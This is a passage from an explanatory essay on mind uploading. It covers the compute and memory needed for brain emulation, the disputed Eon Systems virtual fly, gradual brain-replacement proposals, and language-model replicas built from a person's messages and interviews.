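Nobody knows how much computing power a human emulation needs, because nobody knows how much detail it must include. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. A narrower estimate requires choosing a model, and a reasonable choice is the more detailed of two scenarios from Zanichelli and colleagues. It gives each neuron five compartments and includes synapses that weaken with use and recover, but leaves out long-term learning.

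In that scenario, the computer updates every synapse and neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. Each synapse takes about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 per second, so 170 trillion synapses take about 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The 86 billion neurons add only 3 × 10¹⁷, for a total of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. Its much faster circuits for multiplying dense matrices would help little, because the brain's connections are sparse and irregular. Running the human brain in real time would therefore take about 209,000 of these chips for the arithmetic alone.

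Most of that work is wasted. If the average neuron fires about once a second, a given synapse is nearly idle in almost every update. Event-driven software skips the idle steps and recalculates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which takes perhaps 100 operations. The synapses then need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the total falls to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, which about 4,700 chips could handle.

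The memory requirement doesn't shrink in the same way, because the computer must store idle synapses as well as busy ones. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Variables for long-term learning would roughly double that, but storing some values less precisely would offset part of that increase, so 3 to 5 petabytes is a fair range. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288.

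| Synapse state | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 3 petabytes | 37,500 | about 10,400 |
| 5 petabytes | 62,500 | about 17,400 |

So anyone running the emulation would have to buy tens of thousands of H100s for their memory and leave most of their computing capacity idle. The larger chips would leave less capacity to spare. Event-driven software loses some of its advantage when spikes have to travel between thousands of chips. If it cut the arithmetic only tenfold, the emulation would need about 21,000 chips at H100 speed, which is more than the number of larger chips needed for memory.

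Without event-driven software, memory is an even worse obstacle, because the computer would have to read 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times a second, or 27 exabytes a second. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second, so it would take about nine million of them.

The imbalance between processing power and memory has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer from 2004, with El Capitan, an American one from 2024. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold between them and memory only 540-fold. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory could, in theory, just hold one human brain in this scenario. The links between chips are also a problem. The Fudan network mentioned earlier, which ran on 14,000 chips, was far slower than a real brain even with a much simpler neuron model.

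### How much of a body it needs

An emulated brain also needs something to sense and something to move. People disagree about how closely its new body must resemble the original. A pianist's skill depends on the exact length and weight of their fingers, and mood depends on hormones that the rest of the body produces. Someone who wanted to feel like themselves might therefore need a fairly accurate simulation of their own hands and body chemistry.

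But people lose limbs, receive cochlear implants and live with paralysis without becoming someone else. A rough body would probably be enough to preserve memory and character, as long as the emulation could learn to use it. That again depends on update rules, because a frozen emulation could not adapt to a body that differed from the original.

### How to tell whether an emulation works

Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal brain emulation to reach a set level on each of seven features. The table gives the two ends of each scale and shows where the model by Shiu and colleagues falls.

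| Feature | Pure simulation | Most demanding level | Fly model (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | random or invented | complete connectome with verified synapses | near-complete connectome, without electrical synapses |
| Neurons included | small circuit | roughly the whole body | nearly the whole central brain |
| Cell types | one | diverse, perhaps with non-neuronal cells | two: excitatory and inhibitory |
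| Learning | none | full, with synapses growing and disappearing | none |
| Neuron model | – | several compartments | single points |
| Neuromodulation | none | several interacting systems with feedback | none |
| Time resolution | none, or very coarse | microseconds | fine enough for spikes |

The fly model scores well on wiring and coverage and badly on almost everything else.

Zanichelli and colleagues discuss two kinds of test for accuracy, which the table doesn't measure. The first tests a model against held-out neural activity, meaning recordings that the modellers didn't use to build it. In ZAPBench, the most developed version, a program is given 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and has to predict the next 30 seconds. The recordings have one frame per second, which is far too slow to show individual spikes. A program could also do well by learning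 statistical regularities, without reproducing anything about how the fish's brain works.

The second test is behavioural. Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a convincing dam. The test is designed to assess only behaviour, so a good simulation could pass without reproducing how the animal's brain works.

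Perturbation helps distinguish an emulation from a program that has only learned to imitate normal activity. If experimenters silence a neuron in the animal and modellers silence the same neuron in the emulation, both should change in the same way. There is no particular reason to expect the imitation to match. Shiu and colleagues tested their fly model partly with perturbations.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

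In March 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released videos of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) quotes him calling the fly "a real uploaded animal".

A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) set out how it worked. The fly ran in a loop of four steps:

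1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activated the matching sensory neurons in the fly model by Shiu and colleagues.
2. The brain model ran for 15 ms.
3. Software read a handful of output neurons and turned their activity into commands. One neuron type meant "walk forward", two others meant "turn", and MN9 meant "eat".
4. The virtual body carried out the commands for 15 ms, which changed what the fly sensed, and the loop began again.

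The body was NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints. It came with controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate a walking fly. The connectome selected the action, and the controllers moved the legs to perform it. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control these movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A real fly's brain also sends its commands through more than 1,000 output neurons, but Eon used only a few. The company set by hand how strongly each of those few affected the body, and conceded that the activity of the visual system in its demo was "somewhat decorative".

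Probably the most damaging criticism comes from *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, which says that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, eat; otherwise, walk) could have replaced the connectome and the video would have looked much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the controllers would turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a tidy step, so faults in the brain might not show in the body's movements.

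Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the group connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body, trained the connection between them, and got the body to walk. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said a random network might have done as well in Eon's demo.

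The comparison isn't exact. The Transmitter says Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon Systems describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the missing control is a run of the same fly with its wiring shuffled. Shiu and colleagues had done this for the brain model alone, and the signal disappeared, but Eon published no such comparison for the fly with a body.

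Eon's replies varied with who was speaking. Andregg stood by the claim but told The Verge that uploading was not "a binary concept" and came in levels. Philip Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Ken Hayworth, who had privately advised the company, said he had warned it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The fly isn't even a minimal emulation by the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom is Shiu, because it can't learn. The engineering is still useful, as the first loop to join a whole-brain connectome model to a body and a world.

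Andregg also cited "91% behavior accuracy", which puzzled The Verge's reporter and which Eon's write-up didn't explain. The figure appears to come from Shiu and colleagues, who compared 164 of their model's predictions with experiments and found that 91 percent agreed. Nearly all the predictions were about which neurons respond to a taste or a touch, or what happens to the feeding tube when someone switches a neuron on or off, and none involved a virtual body.

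Most of the 164 came from a single experiment, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron and watched whether the fly extended its feeding tube. The model predicted that 11 types would make it do so, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, which may be where Futurism got the "95 percent accuracy" in its story. But only 14 of the 106 types made the fly extend its feeding tube, so guessing "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. On the rest of the 164, the model's accuracy was 84 percent.

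That is still a good result for a model with one tuned number, and the errors help show what the model leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a quiet neuron has no effect, and the model missed at least one cell type that probably works by releasing others from inhibition. It also missed a neuron that seems to signal with neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include. The results depended heavily on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. In flies it can excite or inhibit, and when the team made it excitatory throughout the model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

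Hobbyists soon imitated Eon. In September 2026, after the male fly's connectome appeared in print, they connected it to Doom, Minecraft and Bitcoin trading. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demos whose code he could inspect didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one said it had trained on a single music track and didn't work on others. Researchers have also begun to run proper controls. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, reports one study in which the fly's wiring beat randomly rewired versions on two artificial tasks, and another in which it had no consistent advantage. The male map includes the nerve cord, so a future virtual fly could at least use its own wiring to move its legs.

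### What a human emulation would have to pass

Behaving like a fly is a useful target for a fly emulation, but an upload has to behave like one particular person. The Carboncopies Foundation asks whether it carries "the specific memories or synaptic weights of an individual". Destructive scanning makes this awkward to test because it destroys the original, which testers would want to compare with the upload. The comparison data would have to be collected before the scan, and no existing method records every neuron in a mouse's brain, let alone a human's.

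Private memories would be the best check on identity. Before preservation, the person could write down a few hundred things that nobody else knows and no other record contains, and leave the list with someone who has no contact with the developers. The test should also ask about some events that never happened. Like the diary model described earlier, a language model trained on the person's messages would tend to invent answers about both real and false events, and its answers about the false ones would show that it was making things up. Because people forget and misremember, the emulation's score should be judged against the consistency of the person's own memory, which they could measure by taking the test twice, a year apart.

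A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the memories might be missing from the scan or the neuron models might be too crude to retrieve them. Even a success would not show that the emulation could learn, because one that could not change might still answer every question correctly if the testers restarted it between questions.

Recognition by relatives is a weaker test, though it would probably persuade more people. Relatives respond to turns of phrase, jokes and opinions, which are what a simulation imitates best. They may also badly want to recognize the person. Testers could make the test fairer by having relatives talk to both the emulation and a language model trained on the same person's writings, without knowing which is which. If they can't tell the two apart, their recognition isn't evidence of brain emulation.

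Testers could also perturb the emulation, by simulating a sleepless night or a dose of a sedative that the person once took, and compare the effects with the person's own history. They would also need to test long-term learning, for example by teaching the emulation a language and checking months later what it remembered. None of this would settle whether the emulation is conscious. It might not even settle whether the update rules are right, because a slow change in temperament could take years to become obvious, and the family might blame it on the strangeness of waking up as an upload.

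## Replacing the living brain piece by piece

Destructive scanning leaves no living brain to compare the emulation with. With gradual replacement, the person would stay alive throughout and could try out each artificial part before giving up the tissue it replaces. That is an engineering advantage, but most people who prefer this route prefer it because their experience would never stop. Philosophers disagree about whether uninterrupted experience makes a difference to survival.

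### Moravec's surgeon

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published the best-known version in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The patient lies awake with their skull open while a robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on their brain. As Moravec retold it in *After Life* (1989), the operation goes like this:

1. The hand maps the chemistry of the top few millimetres of brain and records the spikes passing through them.
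2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and feeds it the same inputs as the living tissue.
3. The surgeon and the patient compare the two sets of outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they nearly match.
4. The patient presses a button. Electrodes override the tissue and send the program's output to the rest of the brain instead. The patient should notice no difference.
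5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.

When the skull is empty, the surgeon lets the old body die and connects the computer to a new one.

The hard part is intercepting every signal that passes between the model and the surrounding tissue. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes a version in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons, using tiny relays. The cortex has 164 trillion synapses and 16 billion neurons, or about 10,000 synapses per neuron. A clump would therefore receive input through about a million synapses, nearly all of it from neurons outside the clump. The whole brain would contain 860 million clumps, so replacing one per second would take 27 years.

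A bad model should show up as a mismatch in step 3 or a strange feeling in step 4. But pressing a button for a few seconds can't reveal faulty update rules, which might take months to do noticeable harm. Patients are also unreliable judges of their own brains. Some people who go blind after a stroke in the visual cortex insist that they can still see. The surgeon could run each model beside the living tissue for three months before removing that tissue, but with 200 layers, each half a millimetre thick, that would take 50 years.

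Moravec didn't think gradual replacement was necessary for survival. He thought a faithful copy made all at once would be just as good as the original.

### Memory prostheses

The closest thing anyone has built to Moravec's model is a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps form new memories. Signals normally pass from its CA3 region to its CA1 region. Berger and colleagues recorded spikes in CA3, used a model to predict how CA1 should respond, and stimulated CA1 to match. They tested this in rats after disabling the natural connection with chemicals. The rats succeeded at a memory task over 90 percent of the time with the prosthesis and under 50 percent without it, according to the review *Memory Prosthesis*.

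The human results are weaker. In the first trial, eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury did about 35 percent better at recognising something they had recently seen, though *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* cautions that nobody knows how widely this applies. A later study, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, used fixed stimulation patterns for particular categories of image. Memory performance changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, improving in roughly 15 percent and worsening in roughly 8 percent.

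It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the model. Fast stimulation of the hippocampus at a fixed rate often impairs memory, and *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* suggests that model-based stimulation may help because it never exceeds 20 pulses a second. If so, some of the improvement could come from a suitable rhythm rather than from a good copy of the patient's own signals. The human trials also left the hippocampus in place, so the device assisted the tissue and did not replace it.

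### Replacing neurons one at a time

Nanoscale devices might do Moravec's operation from inside the brain. Each device would sit beside one neuron and record the neuron's inputs and spikes until it could predict the neuron's behaviour, then take over its synapses and dismantle it. To replace the neuron, the device would have to detect neurotransmitters at thousands of synapses, release its own, respond to neuromodulators and change with experience. At least until its last living neighbour was replaced, it would also need chemical connections to living neurons and probably electronic ones to neighbouring devices.

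Heat would also be a problem. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or a quarter of a billionth of a watt per neuron, and devices that used much more would overheat the tissue around them. To finish in ten years, the devices would have to replace about 270 neurons every second.

Before a swap, failure would show up as a mismatch between the device's predictions and the neuron's spikes. Afterwards, it might show up as inflammation, seizures, or a slow change in character that nobody could trace to a particular device. In Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, a neuroscientist thinks this approach would make uploading much easier but says nobody can yet replace even a single neuron.

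### Watanabe's artificial hemispheres

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, would avoid most of these tiny connections by working where the brain's wiring is bundled. Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes his plan. Engineers would first scan the brains of dead donors, build a spiking network with the wiring of a generic human brain, and train it on something like a lifetime of video. Surgeons would then cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, along with two smaller bundles. They would insert a chip with electrodes on both sides into the gap.

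Each living hemisphere would now work with an artificial version of the opposite one. As the person recalled memories, naturally or because the electrodes prompted them, the artificial hemispheres would store their own copies. When the living hemispheres eventually died, engineers would join the two artificial ones. A University of Oxford ethics blog calls this "split and merge". Moravec had suggested a similar method, in which a cable would connect the cut callosum to a computer. The computer would learn to imitate the brain and take over as the brain aged.

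The corpus callosum has about 250 million axons. The device that Neuralink, a US implant company, first put into a person in 2024 had 1,024 electrodes, so one electrode per axon would take about 244,000 such devices. A surface chip from Columbia University, published in 2025, has 65,536 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at once. The cut axons would also have to grow onto Watanabe's chip, and axons in the adult brain rarely regrow. He hopes a coating of living tissue would give them something to attach to.

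Watanabe might not need every axon in the corpus callosum. UC Santa Barbara researchers and their collaborators found that a small intact part of it can be enough to keep the hemispheres fully integrated. This makes the interface look more feasible but his main test less useful. In OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), an abstract for a talk in Okinawa, he proposes asking whether the left and right halves of the visual field look like a single whole. If the interface failed completely, the patient would resemble people who have had their callosum cut to treat epilepsy. Some of those patients, shown the word "brush", could find a brush with the right hand but not the left. But if a few connections are enough for unity, a patient might pass the test while most of the interface did nothing.

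Memory transfer looks like the weakest step. It would copy only what the person recalled, and nobody recalls their temperament or their sense of balance. Those would have to come from a network based on other people's brains. But Watanabe thinks the hardest part is tuning that network until it behaves like a mammal's brain. In 2022, he thought the hardware could be ready in about a decade if the interface went well.

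### Hébert's new cortex

The biologist Jean Hébert wants to defeat ageing by replacing old brain tissue with young tissue. This would test whether memories and skills can move out of old tissue without the person losing them, though it wouldn't produce an upload.

In *Progressive brain tissue replacement and engineering replacement tissue to reverse damage* (2023), Hébert proposes using stem cells to grow tissue that resembles the cortex of an early fetus. Surgeons would add some of it to the space left by the brain's natural shrinkage. They would then use optogenetics to silence a small spot of old cortex with light, and slowly widen the spot while the patient kept using the functions located there. Once those functions had moved elsewhere, surgeons would remove the silent tissue and graft young tissue in its place. Hébert estimates that six to ten operations over 20 years could replace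 the whole brain.

Nobody would have to read or copy any information, because the brain would move it on its own. If the silent area spread too fast, the patient might start losing words or control of a hand. The doctors could then stop and let the old tissue switch back on, as long as they had not removed it.

Hébert's best evidence comes from slow-growing brain tumours. MIT Technology Review's *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little* describes a man with a benign tumour the size of an orange, whose speech and behaviour never seemed to change, even after surgeons removed the tumour. A stroke can destroy the same area in minutes, and the damage is often permanent. ARPA-H's *Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT)* (2025), a call for proposals from the US health research agency that hired Hébert, says that most patients with severe damage cannot regain lost abilities.

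The tumour evidence supports a slower schedule than his. Low-grade gliomas, a common kind of slow-growing tumour, typically widen by about 4 mm a year, so one would take about 17 years to reach the size of an orange (roughly 180 cm³). Replacing a 1,200 cm³ brain in six to ten operations means replacing 120 to 200 cm³ every two or three years, which is at least five times as fast as the tumour grows. Surgeons could work in several places at once, but the rest of the brain would then have to take over more functions at the same time.

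Speech is also an easy case, because people use it every day, and Hébert expects functions to move as long as the patient is using them. But a childhood memory that hasn't come to mind for 30 years might disappear without the patient knowing.

### What the grafts can do

Hébert's group has put human cells into the visual cortex of adult mice and found that the new neurons responded to light, weakly after four weeks and more strongly later. Hébert says existing grafts still lack some cell types and the cortex's normal layers. In 2025, ARPA-H concluded that no cortical graft had shown functional replacement, in which the graft's circuits encode information useful to the animal. Rusty Gage, a pioneer of neural transplants at the Salk Institute, told MIT Technology Review that if such transplants worked, researchers in the field would all be doing more of them.

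Researchers have to switch a graft off to prove that it works. The profile *Preventing the brain from aging* gives the example of replacing the patch of motor cortex that controls a forefinger. If the patient can move the finger, but loses that ability when researchers silence the new cells, the graft is controlling the movement.

The most striking graft so far is probably one from Stanford. *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the team bred mice that lacked nearly all of their cortex and transplanted organoids, small clusters of lab-grown human brain tissue, into the newborns. The human cells formed working connections with the mouse brain and spinal cord, according to *EXPERT REACTION* (Scimex, 2026). But these mice had no mature cortex, so the experiment could not show whether functions can move from mature cortex into a graft. *Inside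 the mice growing human brain tissue* (Move the Needle, 2026) notes that mice missing most of their cortex could still walk and explore, and only closer testing revealed problems with coordination and memory. A patient who seemed fine after losing some cortex would need equally close testing.

ARPA-H is now funding a five-year attempt at functional grafts. Its *Beyond Supportive Therapy* says the work will start with strokes in the motor cortex. The agency expects each implant to grow to at most about 1 cm³, so one of Hébert's operations would need well over a hundred of them. EverGlade's *ARPA-H's BRAINS Initiative to Advance Functional Brain Tissue Repair* says that in a related 2026 call for proposals, the agency asked teams to address the grafts' internal structure, connections with the host brain and function there, and to show that grafts gain a blood supply within 48 hours and survive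 for at least 21 days.

### Why a scanner can't read a living brain

No known method can scan a living brain in enough detail to follow axons 50 nanometres across, which would require distinguishing points about 10 nanometres apart. A method that could do this from outside, without surgery, would be much simpler than replacing the brain piece by piece.

The sharpest MRI scans resolve details about 100 micrometres across. At 10 nanometres, each three-dimensional pixel would have a trillionth of the volume and give a trillionth of the signal. Averaging repeated scans improves the signal only in proportion to the square root of the scanning time, so making up the loss would take 10²⁴ times as long. The water molecules that produce the signal also drift about a micrometre in a thousandth of a second, which is 20 times the width of a thin axon.

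Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared laser light, resolve details about a micrometre across in living tissue, but scattering limits them to a depth of about a millimetre. X-rays can go deeper, but at this resolution they would deliver millions of times the lethal dose. Electrons can barely cross a micrometre of tissue. Sensors outside the skull pick up the mixed fields of huge numbers of neurons, and many different patterns of activity can produce the same reading.

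Moravec's surgeon avoids the problem of depth, because removing each layer exposes the next. But the surgeon still couldn't see the synapses. Devices inside the brain could get close enough to detect them. Sending the data out over ten years would be fairly easy, since 3 to 5 petabytes would require only 10 to 16 megabytes a second. The difficulty is getting a sensor next to every synapse without damaging the brain.

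### Gradual replacement or a destructive scan

| | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | none | possible at each step until surgeons remove or cut tissue |
| Surgical risk | the patient is already legally dead | repeated or very long brain surgery on a living person |
| Information captured | structure and some chemistry, at one moment | activity over months or years, but little fine structure |
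| Cost | under $1 billion if mapping falls to one cent per neuron | unknown |
| Consent | once, in advance | at every step |

The surgical risk grows with each operation. If each of Hébert's operations had a 2 percent chance of killing or seriously disabling the patient, the total risk over six to ten operations would be 11 to 18 percent. Replacing every neuron with a neuron-sized device at one cent each would cost $860 million before installation. Hébert asked ARPA-H for $110 million just to test his ideas in monkeys and other animals.

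The biggest advantage of the gradual route is probably that a living brain can supply recordings of its activity, which many neuroscientists say a static snapshot lacks. But the two routes overlap. Watanabe's plan needs destructive scans of donors' brains, and Moravec's surgeon would need a detailed understanding of neurons that might have to come from similar scans.

The option to stop partway has limited value, because someone who stopped halfway would depend for life on the artificial half and on whoever maintained it. Consent would also be harder to interpret, because a faulty implant could change the patient's judgement about whether to continue. The first volunteers for tissue grafts will probably be stroke patients, who have already lost the tissue that surgeons would replace.

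## Rebuilding a person from their digital traces

Reconstructing a person from their digital traces doesn't require their brain, and it is the only one of the three routes that already produces something you can talk to. The result is a simulation rather than an emulation. How much that matters depends partly on the simulation's quality, which researchers have now tested fairly thoroughly.

### How a language model plays a particular person

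Developers start by collecting interviews, messages, diaries or recordings. They can then use this material in three ways, often in combination:

- Prompting: they paste text about the person into the model's input and tell the model to answer as that person would.
- Retrieval: software cuts a long archive into short passages, finds the ones closest in meaning to the current conversation, and pastes in only those.
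- Fine-tuning: they train the model further on the person's own messages, which changes the model itself.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used prompting and retrieval to build a replica of their lead author. He supplied 434,085 messages from six platforms, including Tinder, and other people had written 61 percent of them. He also took a personality test and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software retrieved 50 passages of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). If the messages averaged seven words, the archive held about 3 million words, so each reply drew on less than 1 percent of it.

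Fine-tuning and retrieval seem to capture different things about a person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked several replicas of one volunteer what films they liked. The fine-tuned replica gave a short answer in the volunteer's style, while the one using retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Replicas that combined the two methods did best.

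### Mindfiles and sideloads

The futurist and biotech executive Martine Rothblatt proposed something similar in her 2014 book *Virtually Human*. A "mindfile" would hold a person's recorded memories, opinions and mannerisms, and software would turn it into a "mindclone", which she expected to be conscious. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a repost of an MIT Technology Review article, lists mindclones as currently "available in unconscious formats".

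*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a version that people can try now. A person lists facts about themselves, starting with the most predictive, and a language model uses the list as its prompt. The person then talks to the model, corrects its mistakes and repeats the process. The resulting "sideload" produces a stream of private thoughts as well as replies. Turchin and Sitelew call this the only technology for immortality that worked as of 2024, a claim that assumes a good enough model of someone counts as their survival.

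*Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes an attempt to build a sideload of someone who had died and so couldn't correct it. The mindfile contained 2,000 pages of private communications, 1,300 pages of scientific publications and material from Kiriluk's mother, about 3 million tokens in total. The sideload's builder had the coding agent Claude Code play Kiriluk, with a long-term memory that saved every chat. The sideload often forgets things and keeps coming back to his unfinished PhD.

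### Predicting a person's answers

In 2024, a Stanford-led team gave 1,052 American adults a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer, then had a language model predict their answers to other questions. The volunteers answered those questions twice, two weeks apart, which showed how consistent they were. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model's predictions were 85 percent as accurate as the volunteers' own repeat answers.

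That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The team has since rebuilt the replicas with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) now reports 72.8 percent accuracy for replicas built from interviews and surveys combined, against 79.5 percent for the volunteers' own repeat answers. The replicas were therefore 92 percent as accurate as the volunteers. But a model given only demographics, such as age, race and politics, was right 60.4 percent of the time, which is 76 percent as accurate as the volunteers, and guessing the most common answer every time did almost as well. The interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic model's accuracy and the volunteers' own.

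They didn't help with economic games, in which volunteers divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger. Park and three colleagues have a financial interest in Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though the team collected its data before the company existed.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test with "digital twins", each a model prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, these twins had been right about 72 percent of the time, while people repeated their own answers roughly 82 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and gave their twins the same questions.

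| Test | No personal information | Demographics only | Detailed personal data | The person, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park: survey accuracy | 59.3% (most common answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Park: personality, correlation | – | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Park: economic games, average error | 0.28 (average choice) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Peng: accuracy in new studies | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |
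| Peng: correlation in new studies | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – |

Peng's accuracy figures give partial credit for near misses, so even random answers scored 63 percent. The correlation is more informative because it measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. Say two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while detailed twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the detailed twins put the two people in the right order. In the new studies, detailed twins ordered people a little better than demographic twins did, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

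The two results conflict less than they seem to. Park's interviews covered people's lives and views, and many of the survey questions covered similar topics. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng's studies included newly designed situations, which are closer to what an upload would face every day.

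The twins are better at describing groups than individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Shuffling such twins among their owners would leave the average unchanged. This may be good enough for market research, but it is close to total failure for someone who wants to survive as their twin.

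Social media posts seem even weaker material than surveys. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users. Reading a user's posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and the models often gave middling scores to people with extreme personalities. When the team supplied the personality scores directly, GPT-4 could act them out fairly well, so it probably struggled mainly to infer personality from the posts. The models were mostly old by 2026 standards.

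### Fooling friends

Conversation is a more natural test, and the replicas do better at it. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found that a small fine-tuned model with added memory passed for the real person 44 percent of the time in blind chats, compared with 25 percent for the best model that relied on prompting.

How convincing a replica seems depends on who judges it. Guo and colleagues built their replicas from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages, then asked judges to rank the replicas' answers alongside the volunteer's own. Five strangers, who had read a short profile, significantly preferred one replica's answers to the real ones. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years most often picked the real answers. The underlying model was small, and a larger one might do better, but the gap between the two groups is a good reason to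 distrust demonstrations to strangers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary Turing tests, where GPT-4.5 passed as human more than 70 percent of the time by playing a fictional character, which doesn't show that it could resemble a real person.

Wellyanto and colleagues had friends and colleagues of their lead author chat with two participants at once and guess which was him. Judges chose an AI replica of him over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the replica in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Judges also struggled in an earlier version without AI, identifying their friend in only 17 of 30 rounds.

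The game also leaves out the questions that would be hardest for a replica, which are the kind that matter to someone hoping to survive as one. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have made the game too easy.

### How much of a person fits in text

A person who speaks 16,000 words a day for 70 years says about 410 million words. A full transcript would take up about 2.5 gigabytes at six bytes per word. The state of a brain's synapses would take up 3 to 5 petabytes by the estimate given earlier, at least 1.2 million times as much. Most people leave far less than a full transcript. The 169,000 messages that Wellyanto's lead author sent would come to about 7 megabytes at seven words each.

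Information theory makes the difficulty precise. Let *H*(*B*) be the average number of bits needed to specify the state of a brain *B*, and *H*(*T*) the number needed to specify the traces *T* that the person left. Then

*H*(*B* | *T*) ≥ *H*(*B*) − *H*(*T*)

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the brain that remains after reading all the traces. A 2.5-gigabyte transcript can remove at most 2.5 gigabytes of uncertainty. Storage size is only a rough guide to *H*(*B*), because some synapses may be predictable from others, but the gap is so large that the traces almost certainly can't determine the whole brain.

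This is why the diary model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe can't recover the missing childhood holiday. Suppose two women kept identical diaries, but one spent the summer she was six by the sea and the other spent it in the mountains. Training on either diary would produce the same model, so it could not have the correct memory for both women.

A defender of reconstruction can reply that most of those petabytes have little to do with who someone is. Much of the brain's wiring keeps the body balanced or turns light into shapes, and a generic human version of it might be enough. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that a person retains about a billion bits of learned information in a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. If he was even roughly right, the information that makes someone an individual could be a tiny fraction of those petabytes.

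Park's results give this reply some support. When the team deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, the replicas kept 74 percent of their advantage over demographics. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries preserved 91 percent of it. So the information that predicts someone's attitudes seems to be fairly compact. But attitudes are easier to infer than memories, because people who share one opinion tend to share others, while someone's views on taxation don't reveal where they went on holiday at six. Even if everything that matters fits into 125 megabytes, a person's messages might contain very little of it. Half of the conversations in Wellyanto's archive had five messages or fewer.

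### Could a superhuman AI infer the rest?

Turchin has also proposed that a future superintelligent AI could reconstruct people from the traces they left, including people who died long before it existed. Such an AI might infer far more than a human could from a person's choice of words or a pause in a recording.

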